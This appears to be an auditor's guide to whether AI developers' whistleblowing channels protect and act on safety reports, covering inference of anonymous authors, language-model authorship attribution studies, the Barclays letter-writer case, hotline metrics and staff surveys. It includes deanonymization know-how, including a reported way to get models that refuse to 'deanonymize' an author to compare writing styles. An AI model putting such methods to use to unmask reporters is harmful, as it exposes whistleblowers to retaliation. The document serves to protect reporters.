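Suppose someone anonymously reports that a developer cut short a test of whether its model could help with biological weapons. Eight people knew this, and two of them had objected in a meeting. Anyone guessing who wrote the report would consider each objector five times as likely as any of the other six.

To estimate probabilities, we can give each objector a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 1. The weights add up to 16, so each objector has a 5/16, or 31%, chance of being the author, and the chance that it was one of the two is 63%. Making this inference doesn't require looking at a log or breaking a rule. The factor of five is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Each objector's chance would be 20% if they were only twice as likely as the others to have written the report, and 38% if they were ten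 times as likely.

A manager who wants to punish the author doesn't need to know which of the two objectors wrote the report. Leaving both off the next project would probably punish the author. But there is a 37% chance that neither of them wrote it, and then both would be punished for speaking openly in a meeting.

The suspicion falls as more people know:

| People who knew | Each objector | Both objectors | Each other person |
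|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| 40 | 10% | 21% | 2% |
| 92 | 5% | 10% | 1% |

To test whether anonymous reports can be traced, an auditor can take closed reports and use meeting invitations and document permissions to count how many people knew the main fact on the day each report arrived. The auditor should record only the number, because a list of names would show who might have written the report.

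### Identifying authors with language models

Language models can now often identify an author from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public. The model had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, and it identified the right author for 55% of the reviews. Reviewers at such a conference are much like the research staff of an AI developer.

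How accurately the model identified a writer depended on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. When asked how familiar it was with someone, the model gave answers that predicted whether it could identify their writing. An auditor could therefore ask a model how familiar it is with each member of a safety team to see who is most likely to be identified, without showing it any reports.

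People who have published little are safer from this method. In tests the journalist Kelsey Piper described in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, but it couldn't identify friends who had written little in public under their own names. When she gave it one friend's messages from a group chat, it wrongly named two other members of the group. At a company, an error like that could cast suspicion on an innocent colleague.

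*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found much weaker results with open models. The best one chose the right author 43% of the time from three candidates and 8% of the time from fifteen, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing. But these models had only a label for each candidate and no writing samples, whereas an employer has years of each employee's messages.

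Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, measured how much samples of a journalist's writing helped GPT-4.1, a much older model, decide whether that journalist wrote a given news article. The F1 score, which is 1 when the model finds all of the journalist's articles and wrongly attributes none, was 0.67 with 10 samples and 0.83 with 500, and more than about 300 samples added little. The score fell to 0.36 when the model had to tell ten journalists apart.

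Evidence from writing style is much stronger when combined with information about who knew of the concern. Suppose a model picks the right author from the eight suspects 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other seven. If it picks one of the two objectors, the probability that this person wrote the report rises from 31% to 83%. If it picks one of the six who stayed quiet, the probability rises from 6% to 41%.

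Rewriting a report in another style doesn't hide its facts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web for the people behind online profiles, working mostly from what those people had written about themselves. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News forum users, and nine in ten of their guesses were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers removed the users' links to their LinkedIn pages for the test, but people who had posted such links were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

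A harder test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agents proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged 9 of those names correct but couldn't fully verify them.

Each extra detail makes an anonymous writer easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues ran another experiment that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed. The method identified 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone reporting a safety concern should leave out details the handler doesn't need, such as how long they have worked on a project.

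Refusals by AI models offer anonymous reporters little protection. Zhang and Zhang found that a model usually refused to "deanonymize" an author but often compared the text's style with that of known authors when asked. Some staff at an AI developer may also have access to versions trained not to refuse.

### Barclays' search for a letter-writer

In June 2016 the British bank Barclays received two anonymous letters about a senior executive it had recently hired. The first, supposedly from a shareholder, also questioned the conduct of the chief executive, James Staley, who had worked with the new executive before. The second was supposedly from Barclays employees.

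The *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what Staley did next. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to identify the author of the first letter. Senior colleagues advised him against it the next day, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him by phone that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. Staley took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, but didn't check. On 11 July he told security that he had clearance to resume the search.

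Security sent the envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the sender had bought the postage, and what it cost. Security then tried to get video of the purchase but couldn't, and the search ended without identifying anyone.

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he had lacked integrity. As a subject of the complaint, he should have kept his distance from the investigation.

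New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) reports that one of the bank's analysts got a US postal inspector to help by describing the letter as "a threat to the bank". The regulator also found that Barclays had excused its directors and most senior managers from whistleblowing training.

The regulators' accounts differ on how clearly colleagues warned Staley. The FCA concluded that he had misunderstood the 8 July call. In the New York account, the head of the whistleblowing team told him expressly that the bank was treating both letters as whistleblowing and that he must not try to identify the authors. Compliance recorded that it had updated him but, according to Hamblin, never wrote down its warnings.

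Barclays' policy allowed staff to unmask an anonymous whistleblower only if investigators found that the allegations were false and malicious. Before the investigation finished, Staley had already decided that they were, even though he believed some of the older allegations about the executive were true. An auditor should check whether an AI developer's policy has a similar exception, who can invoke it, and whether they must wait for the investigation to end.

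Barclays' rules looked reasonable on paper, so the auditor should also look for attempts to identify people who reported anonymously. The evidence would be in the security team's job requests, records of searches with leak-hunting tools, and invoices from outside investigators, especially in the weeks after an anonymous report. Until the end of 2020, British regulators required Barclays to tell them each year about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. An AI developer could give its independent directors the same kind of annual report.

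### Remedies and their costs

An outside hotline with two-way messaging keeps connection records from the company and lets a handler ask the author questions. The author gets a code and has to log in again to see any reply, so the conversation ends if they lose the code or never return. Their answers can also reveal more about them, so handlers should ask only for what they need to check the concern.

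Using a personal device away from the office avoids the company's logs, but it makes attaching evidence risky. OpenAI's policy lists taking documents outside its IT system as misconduct "unless protected by law", and an employee may not know whether that exception applies. It is safer to describe where the document is and let the handler retrieve it. The handler should collect a whole folder, since opening one obscure file would reveal to its owner what the report was about. A developer could also have everyone open the hotline page on a work laptop during training, which would make a logged visit less revealing.

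Handlers can paraphrase a report before passing it on. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, an ordinary paraphrase by an AI model lowered the F1 score for tracing a text to its author only from 0.83 to 0.76. When the model first identified the features that revealed the author and then rewrote the text to remove them, the score fell to 0.56, close to chance. Paraphrasing can also weaken a technical warning, as it did when managers summarised the engineers' doubts about the space shuttle Columbia. The handler should therefore send the new version to the author for approval and keep the original under restricted access.

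An employee who asks the company's own AI assistant to disguise a report may leave a copy in the company's logs, next to their name.

OpenAI promises not to share details that could indirectly identify a reporter, but only in its policy's appendix for the European Union. AIWI points out that staff outside the EU can't tell whether they have similar protection. There, a handler could pass on a report's original wording to anyone with a "need to know" without breaking an explicit rule.

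Sharing test results with more staff enlarges the anonymity set. In the example above, raising the number of people who knew from 8 to 40 would cut each objector's share of the suspicion from 31% to 10%. The results have to be shared before the report is written, because people who learn of them afterwards can't have written it. A developer has good reason not to show details of a biological-weapons test to dozens more people, but it could often tell them that the test took place, how long it ran and whether anyone objected.

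Cryptography can prove that a report came from a member of staff without revealing which one. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described one method, the ring signature, in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). Each employee has a public key, which everyone can see, and a matching private key. To sign a report, the author picks a random number for each of the other employees and combines the numbers using those employees' public keys. Only someone with one of the private keys can calculate the last number needed to complete the signature. Anyone can check that the signature is complete, but it looks the same whichever employee made it.

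This would have been useful at Barclays, where Staley assumed the first letter came from an outsider. But every employee needs a key before anyone has something to report, and a signature from a group of eight still narrows the search to those eight people. The basic method also lets one person pose as several. Linkable versions prevent this by showing when the same key has signed twice, but in many of them, a company that kept copies of the private keys could work out who signed. Staff should therefore create their own keys on devices the company doesn't control.

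### Follow-up and false reports

Anonymous reports are harder to follow up because a handler may be unable to question the author or find out how they know what they claim. OpenAI warns staff that it might not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. Offering anonymity may also lead to fewer named reports, as it did in Kaplan and Schultz's experiment with business students.

Anonymity also lets people make false accusations without answering for them, as Staley suspected had happened at Barclays. But the bank's whistleblowing team could investigate the allegations without knowing who had made them. According to the FCA, the team had concluded by mid-September 2016, less than three months after the letters arrived, that it couldn't substantiate the allegations. This doesn't show that the senders had lied.

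False reports are probably less of a problem for safety concerns than for accusations of misconduct. If someone anonymously reports that a team tested the wrong version of a model, the company can check the version without knowing who reported it. A claim that a test is too easy usually needs more discussion, so an employee whose argument depends on their expertise may do better to report confidentially, if they trust the handler.

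### A trial with volunteers

An auditor can test a company's claim of anonymity without putting a real author at risk. Twenty volunteers could each write a short report about the same made-up flaw and submit it in whatever way they think is safest. The company's security team would then try to match reports to volunteers using any records the company holds. Random matching would get about one right on average. If the team matches eight correctly, the auditor should find out which record it used to identify each author.

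The security team may not try hard to prove its own company wrong, so an outside specialist should attempt the matching as well. The auditor should never include a real report in the trial, and should delete the results once the company has fixed the leaks. Because all the volunteers know the same invented fact, the trial tests whether records and writing style identify an author, but not how many people would know the fact in a real report. The auditor has to count those people separately.

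If the hotline passes, the company can say that it doesn't collect information identifying anonymous reporters. It should warn staff that colleagues may still guess a report's author from its content. Before an employee submits the full report, the company should offer to discuss how many people know a given fact.

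## Reading the numbers on reports, outcomes and retaliation claims

A hotline that fully protects its users' identities is still of little use if nobody reports concerns to it or acts on the reports. Case records can show how many people used a company's channels, how long they waited and what changed. But an auditor can easily misread the standard measures, because AI developers usually have few safety cases and most of these measures were designed for fraud and personnel complaints.

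### The measures

| Measure | Formula | A high value could mean | A low value could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports in a year ÷ average headcount × 100 | Staff trust the channel, or a lot is wrong | Little is wrong, managers fix things early, or staff are afraid |
| Anonymous share | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | Staff trust the hotline but not their managers | Staff are happy to give their names, or doubt that the hotline is anonymous |
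| Substantiation rate | Reports found wholly or partly true ÷ closed reports with a finding | Good reports and careful investigators, or only people with proof dare to report | Weak reports or weak investigations |
| Days to acknowledge | Median days from receipt to first reply | Too few handlers | Prompt handlers, or an automatic reply |
| Days to close | Median days from receipt to closure | Thorough work, or neglect | Efficient work, or haste |
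| Share reaching a decision-maker | Concerns a decision-maker received ÷ all concerns | The path works, or handlers pass everything up unsorted | Handlers settle minor points themselves, or block serious ones |
| Share leading to a change | Concerns that changed a decision ÷ all concerns | Leaders listen, or their first decisions are poor | First decisions are sound, or nobody listens |
| Retaliation claims per 100 reports | Claims by people who reported ÷ reports × 100 | Managers punish people, or staff trust the company to deal with it | Managers behave well, or victims keep quiet or leave |

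For the last three measures, the auditor should follow a fixed group of reports, such as all those staff submitted in 2025. Otherwise a concern that has sat in a queue for a year may never appear in the figures. If contractors can use the channel, the headcount should include them.

### What the benchmarks count

The largest set of comparison figures comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and so benefits when companies want more reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), doesn't sell hotlines, but its figures are self-reported by only 134 companies.

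| Measure | NAVEX | ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees (median) | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| Anonymous share | 55% | Over half |
| Substantiation rate | 44% | 24% |
| Days to close | 28 | 49 |
| Reports alleging retaliation | 1.2 per 100 | About 3 per 100 |

Much of the gap in the first row probably comes from different ways of counting. ASIC asked only about designated whistleblower channels. Many of NAVEX's customers also log emails and conversations with managers, and those that track every source had a median of 2.36, compared with 1.06 for those that track only web and hotline reports. NAVEX also leaves out any organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year, whereas 22% of the companies ASIC asked had none. A company of 200 people would need at least five reports per 100 employees to enter NAVEX's data, so the NAVEX median is a poor benchmark for a small AI developer.

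Most of these reports have little to do with dangerous products. Workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility, made up 47.8% of NAVEX's reports. Product quality and safety made up 0.69%, or about one report a year for every 4,700 employees. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would expect about one product-safety report a year, which seems far too few for a company whose leaders warn of catastrophic risks. The auditor has to count safety concerns separately, because a developer could match the overall median with complaints about workplace conduct alone.

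England's health service is a somewhat closer comparison. The National Guardian's Office (2025) collects figures from more than 1,300 "Freedom to Speak Up guardians", who help health workers raise concerns. The guardians received over 38,000 cases in 2024/25, 18.6% more than the year before. In 2023/24, 18.7% of cases involved patient safety or quality, according to NHS England. Only 12% of the 2024/25 cases were anonymous (National Guardian's Office, *Speaking up data*).

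Publicity also affects the number of reports. Among ASIC's companies with 5,000 or more employees, those that trained staff regularly on whistleblowing had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 for those that offered none. Companies that train their staff may differ in other ways. Still, a developer that has just run a training campaign should expect more reports, even if its models are no more dangerous than before.

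### Whether more reports are a good sign

The main evidence on how internal reporting relates to legal outcomes comes from Stubben and Welch's study of NAVEX's records. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019) describes the data as nearly two million reports from about 1,000 listed US companies. The researchers couldn't see names or the text of the reports. They used three measures of how actively each company used its reporting system, including the number of reports from employees, and compared these with later lawsuits and settlements.

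Their own summary of the 2018 working paper, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives these results for an increase of one standard deviation in activity:

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits. If those companies got more reports simply because they had worse problems, they should have faced more lawsuits, so the finding is decent evidence against treating a rise in reports as bad news.

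But good management could explain both the higher number of reports and the fewer lawsuits, since companies that used their systems more were also more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018) accepts that the study shows only a correlation, but advises companies to welcome any increase in reports. Its author disclosed that NAVEX had paid him to write the company's own paper on the research. NAVEX gave the researchers data but no money. A stronger test would be to promote the hotline at randomly chosen sites and compare their outcomes with those at the other sites.

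Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety. A developer could release several models with weak safeguards and face no lawsuit within three years, because nobody exploited the weakness or because nobody traced the harm back to the model.

Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, concluded that second-hand reports were more likely than first-hand ones to contain information that helps prevent lawsuits and government fines. They explain that first-hand reports are more often about minor personal grievances, such as a broken thermostat. They don't suggest acting on a second-hand report without investigating it. But someone sorting safety concerns who dismisses a warning because its author wasn't on the team that ran the test may be rejecting the more useful kind of report.

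### When three reports make a normal year

If staff submit 1.5 reports per 100 people a year, independently and at a steady rate, a safety group of 200 would average three reports a year, or 0.75 a quarter. The Poisson formula then gives a 47% chance of no reports in a given quarter (e⁻⁰·⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47) and a 5% chance of none in a given year (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

The group has a 92% chance of at least one empty quarter each year, so a single empty quarter gives the auditor almost no information. An empty year is worth looking into, and two in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 400. A busy year can also mislead, because the group has an 8% chance of getting six or more reports, at least twice the expected number, even if nothing has changed.

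These figures depend on the assumed rate. At ASIC's median of 0.22 reports per 100 employees, the same group would expect 0.44 reports a year and have a 64% chance of a year with none. The auditor should therefore choose the expected rate and record the reasons for it before seeing the company's figures. Concerns also tend to cluster before a big release, so periods without reports are more common than the formula implies.

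Percentages are nearly meaningless when there are only a few reports. With three closed reports, a single case can change the substantiation rate by 33 percentage points. A table for the board should give the actual counts and cover several years.

### Outcome codes for safety concerns

NAVEX calls a report substantiated if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct. This definition suits a claim someone can check, such as that a team tested the wrong version of a model, but not a disagreement between a researcher and the head of evaluations about whether a test is too easy. Later events may not settle the disagreement either, since a model released after a weak test may turn out to be harmless. If the handler has to pick a code and chooses "unsubstantiated", it will look like a finding that the researcher was wrong.

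A decision-maker can also act on a concern without establishing whether it is true, for example by adding a week of testing. The usual outcome figures don't capture this, because a safety concern that succeeds usually changes a decision without anyone being disciplined. Among the substantiated reports in NAVEX's data, about a third led to discipline and only 7% to a change of policy.

A developer could instead record two things about each concern: whether any factual claim in it was true, and what happened to the decision it was about. These codes would cover the decision:

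| Code | When to use it | What the file must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | The decision-maker stopped, delayed or altered the activity | Both decisions, with dates |
| Decision confirmed with reasons | The decision-maker considered the concern and went ahead | Reasons that answer the concern, written before going ahead |
| Already known | The decision-maker had dealt with the same point before | The earlier record |
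| More evidence ordered | The decision-maker wants another test first | Who will run it and by when; a final code later |
| Overtaken | The release happened before anyone decided | The dates of the concern and the release |
| Not enough information | The handler couldn't understand the concern or get answers from its author | The questions the handler asked |
| Sent elsewhere | The report is about misconduct or a personnel matter | The new case number and its outcome |

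Suppose a developer receives 12 safety concerns in a year. Three change a decision, and four lead decision-makers to confirm a decision and give reasons. Two are already known, two never get past the handler before the relevant release goes ahead, and one lacks information. The share that changed a decision is 25%. The share that reached a decision-maker is 58% counting only the seven that led to a new decision, or 75% if someone also passed on the two already known. An auditor would look first at the two that never got past the handler, even though a conventional report might list them as closed.

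"Already known" is probably the easiest code to abuse. GM's engineers already knew that the cars stalled, but that didn't mean anyone with authority had dealt with the danger. The earlier record therefore has to show that the decision-maker knew of the danger and what they decided. It also helps if the handler tells the report's author which code they chose and keeps any objection in the case file.

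### Retaliation claims

In England's health service, 3% of the 2024/25 cases indicated that someone had suffered for speaking up, compared with 4% in 2022/23. The 2024/25 figure is close to ASIC's figure of about 3% and higher than NAVEX's 1.2%. None of these figures measures how often retaliation happens, because someone whose manager punished them for using a channel may not want to use it again, and someone who has left the company may see no point.

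NAVEX's customers substantiated only 16% of retaliation claims, but some of the other 84% may also have been true. A manager can leave someone off a project for good reasons or to punish them, and the files may look the same either way. The employer is also investigating its own managers. An auditor could ask who investigated each claim and whether they compared the employee's treatment with that of colleagues who hadn't raised a concern.

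A developer with few reports can easily have no retaliation claims. If 3% of reports lead to a claim, a company with 40 reports has a 30% chance of receiving none. Zero claims from 40 reports is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 7%. A compliance head who tells the board there were no retaliation claims last year is therefore telling it very little. To learn more, the auditor has to find out what happened to the people who made the reports.

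Retaliation claims can also rise for good reasons, such as a new policy explaining that excluding someone from meetings counts as retaliation. Retaliation often comes months after a report, at a pay review or a reorganisation, so it makes sense to count claims for at least 12 months after each report.

Feedback from people who reported has a similar weakness. In the English figures, 80% of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again. But the guardians received 9,369 pieces of feedback on more than 38,000 cases, so about three-quarters of cases probably led to no feedback. People who had a bad experience may have been less likely to give any.

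### How companies can distort the figures

Managers who think a high number of reports looks bad have sometimes changed the hotline's phone number or ignored reports, according to Welch and Stubben. A company can also keep the hotline running and change what it counts.

The simplest way to keep a warning out of the log is to treat it as informal feedback. This isn't always dishonest, because staff should settle most technical disagreements informally. But the count depends heavily on where a company draws the line. The companies in ASIC's study said that, on average, only 39% of the disclosures they received qualified for legal protection as whistleblowing. An auditor can sample messages from the safety teams, apply the company's own definition of a safety concern, and count how many should have been logged.

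Marking cases closed before the investigation ends makes a slow channel look fast. Suppose five cases take 5, 10, 40, 60 and 90 days, a median of 40. If the handler sends the two slowest to a research team and marks them closed after one day, the median falls to 5 days, although nobody has worked faster. NAVEX warns that cases closed on the day they arrive are often still under investigation in another department. In 2025, its customers closed between 15% and 25% of reports within a day, depending on the category. The fastest companies in ASIC's data, which averaged less than three weeks per investigation, substantiated 15% of reports, compared with 26% to 33% at the slower ones. The fast group had only four companies, so this is weak evidence that haste leads investigators to miss things.

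The company should count the time spent on a safety concern until the decision-maker decides, regardless of which team has the file. It should also list open cases by age, because the median time for closed cases excludes them.

A company can make its reporting channel look busier by counting questions as reports. Suppose a developer with 1,000 staff receives 6 safety concerns and 14 questions about where to find a policy. It could report a rate of 2.0 per 100 employees with the questions included, or 0.6 without them. Including them would also lower the median closing time if they were answered the same day. Questions belong in a separate row, after someone has checked whether any contained a warning.

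The "not enough information" category can also be misused. NAVEX leaves such cases out of the substantiation rate, so a company with four true reports and six untrue ones can raise its rate from 40% to 57% by moving three of the untrue ones into this category. Some cases in this category may be important. Welch and Stubben found that reports with few details were particularly useful in avoiding lawsuits and fines, partly because some people write very little until they find someone they trust. At the typical organisation in NAVEX's data, people returned to follow up on only 31% of anonymous reports. If a handler closed a vague report after one unanswered question, the auditor should read the original report.

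The best check on all these figures is to recalculate them from the raw records. If an outside provider runs the hotline, the auditor can get the provider's list of submissions and match each one to a case in the company's log. It also helps if nobody's bonus depends on the figures.

### What AI developers publish

AIWI rated six AI developers on the transparency of their whistleblowing systems and found that none published outcome data. It suggests publishing the number of reports received and resolved, a summary of outcomes, retaliation complaints, and the share of people who left the company after reporting. Even with what Anthropic released in its METR review, outsiders can't compare developers on any of these measures.

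In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about their rules but not their case numbers. One developer answered that it commits in its policy to a final outcome within 90 days, but nobody outside the company can tell how often it meets that deadline.

Directors should learn more from the quarterly reports that SB 53 and Anthropic's own policy require. But SB 53 doesn't require those reports to include any of these measures, and companies that choose their own tend to pick the easy ones. Among the companies ASIC studied, 61% tracked the number of reports and 37% tracked how long they took to resolve. None of the six most common indicators showed whether a report had reached someone who could act on it. An AI developer could give its directors a single page showing how many reports reached such a person, how many concerns were still unresolved at release, and how old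 the oldest open case is.

Publishing the same page could reveal who raised a concern. If a developer announced that it had received one concern about biological weapons in the third quarter, colleagues might guess who wrote it. Yearly totals for the whole company would be safer. Developers could also send their figures to an outside body that publishes combined totals, much as England's guardians send non-identifying data to their national office every quarter. That body should also publish the number of developers that reported no concerns, because the combined totals wouldn't show this.

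## Using staff surveys as evidence

A company's case records leave out employees who noticed a danger and told nobody, or told only a manager who wrote nothing down. Collections of whistleblowers' stories, such as the 6 named cases and 16 anonymous reports AIWI has documented from AI and other technology companies, come only from people who spoke up. An anonymous survey can also reach those who stayed quiet.

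### Psychological safety

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team expect that their colleagues won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. She surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company, asking members to rate the accuracy of seven statements on a seven-point scale. They included:

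- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

Agreeing with the first or last statement lowers the score. An AI developer might have to reword the third, because an engineer could think it refers to releasing a risky model. The company then couldn't compare its score directly with published ones.

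Edmondson had discovered the importance of speaking up by accident in an earlier hospital study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She expected better-led units to make fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential staff reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Edmondson also sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

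In Edmondson's study, units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors (a correlation of 0.74). Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. The correlation with coaching was also stronger for errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than for those investigators also found in charts (0.31).

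She couldn't separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected, and eight units is a small sample. But the study supports what Stubben and Welch found about hotlines, that a long list of concerns isn't necessarily a bad sign. The auditor should look first at teams that report nothing and score poorly for psychological safety.

### Whether leaders will act

Someone can be comfortable with their colleagues and still expect senior leaders to ignore them. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wanted images of Columbia's damaged wing, showed his angriest email to a colleague but never sent it to his managers. A survey with questions only about his team might have missed the problem.

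Edmondson proposed that people reveal errors when they believe their team won't reject them and can use the information. In her factory data, confidence in the team's abilities added nothing once she accounted for psychological safety. But she measured confidence in the team, not in senior leaders, so an auditor needs separate questions about leaders. In the 2024 staff survey of England's health service, about 62% felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern.

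Duke Health's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey Technical Report* (2026) has separate sets of questions on teamwork, safety climate and local leadership, and provides free benchmarks from other hospitals. An AI developer would have to add questions about the executives who approve releases, since local leaders usually can't stop a release.

Company-wide averages can also mislead. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that psychological safety is a property of small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, rather than an effect of the organisation's culture.

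### Surveys at nuclear plants and Boeing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects nuclear plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. Its 2005 guidance recommends surveys as one way for a plant's owner to check this, alongside interviews and records of past concerns. NRC inspectors also interview workers, so they don't have to rely on the owner's survey.

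In March 2016 the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about a "chilled work environment" in the operations department of its Watts Bar plant, where operators feared retaliation for raising concerns. The agency acted on what the operators believed, without first having to prove that a manager had punished anyone. This is sensible, because people who fear retaliation can stay silent about a safety problem even if their fear is mistaken.

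In November 2016, four months before the Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees it had authorised to act for the agency. According to the House committee that investigated the crashes, 39% of those who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey showed that many of the people checking Boeing's aircraft felt pressure and that some of them might not say so openly, though it couldn't have shown that the aircraft's software was dangerous.

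Congress later ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel, which reported in February 2024, examined seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Some interviewees, including people authorised to act for the FAA, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel also found that having several reporting systems confused employees about which to use. An auditor would struggle to learn these things from survey percentages, so it makes sense to follow a survey with interviews.

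### Surveys of AI staff

Good survey evidence about AI developers is scarce. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

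The 82% is hard to apply to safety concerns, because it also includes anyone who didn't challenge an exaggerated accuracy figure in a meeting. Some of them may have raised it afterwards. An auditor would also need to know how many people answered, how the agency found them and how many worked at frontier developers. The answers about equity are more useful, since they suggest that staff elsewhere may share the fears that OpenAI's old exit agreements created.

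AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers about reporting channels, and concluded that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's internal system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or was a trap. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't give percentages or say how many people it asked. It also campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so people who distrust their employer may be more willing than others to talk to it.

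A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, reporting channels, and how companies evaluate what staff report. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for. To keep outsiders from skewing the results, AIWI recruits through routes it can verify and includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report but won't compare companies, so an auditor could reuse the survey's questions but couldn't judge one developer from its results.

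AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may only mean that it collects nothing that identifies respondents. But a cautious employee who noticed both statements might close the page, so an auditor should check a survey's privacy notice for contradictions before sending out the survey.

Outside surveys also face resistance. According to Transformer, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI had campaigned among its employees, asking whether they supported internal channels. An auditor with the company's cooperation can avoid that problem and can also get the full staff list needed to calculate a response rate.

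### People who don't answer

Suppose a developer surveys all 1,000 of its staff and 600 answer. Of these, 540 (90%) say they would report a serious safety concern. The other 400 could all be willing to report one, or none of them could be:

- If none would, the true share is 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54%.
- If all would, it is (540 + 400) ÷ 1,000 = 94%.

The survey alone can't narrow this range, which is always as wide as the share of people who didn't answer. A survey company might report a margin of error of about two percentage points for the 90%, but that covers only chance variation in random sampling, not the possibility that frightened people avoid surveys.

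Neither extreme is likely. If 60% of the people who didn't answer would report a concern, the true share would be 78%. The auditor should give the full range first and then explain any assumption used to narrow it. Raising the response rate helps more. If 850 people answered and 90% of them still said they would report a concern, the range would shrink to between 76.5% and 91.5%.

Non-response weakens good survey results more than bad ones. If 60% of staff answer and 39% of those report undue pressure, at least 23% of all staff felt it, whatever the others would have said.

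A survey that anyone can choose to take gives almost no information about the average employee. If 200 of 10,000 eligible people answer and 80% of them distrust their company's channels, the true share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%. The survey would still show that 160 people distrust the channels, and their reasons may be worth reading.

### Running the survey

The company's independent directors should hire an outside firm or university to run the survey and keep the individual answers. The coaching firm CCMI's *Psychological Safety Questionnaire* suggests that someone independent, such as human resources or a team coach, should handle the responses, but human resources isn't independent enough here. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's human resources department warned him for writing to directors. Staff should also be able to answer on their own devices.

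The firm should agree with the company on a minimum group size for reporting results before anyone answers. With a minimum of ten, managers don't see separate results for smaller teams, where they could guess who said what. They could still work out some results by subtraction. If the firm publishes results for a division of 50 and for 45 of its members, anyone can calculate the results for the other five. If all ten people in a group give the same answer, the group's result also reveals what each of them said.

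This rule hides the results of many of the small teams among which Edmondson thinks psychological safety varies. The outside firm can look at those results itself and use them to choose which teams to interview. It should also interview a few other teams, so that an interview doesn't reveal that a team scored badly.

The survey report needs a separate figure for the safety teams, because their members are the most likely to see a dangerous test result. Suppose 40 of the 600 people who answered work on safety, and only 20 of those 40 would report a concern, compared with 520 of the other 560 (93%). The company's overall figure would still be 90%, which would not show that half of the safety staff would stay quiet.

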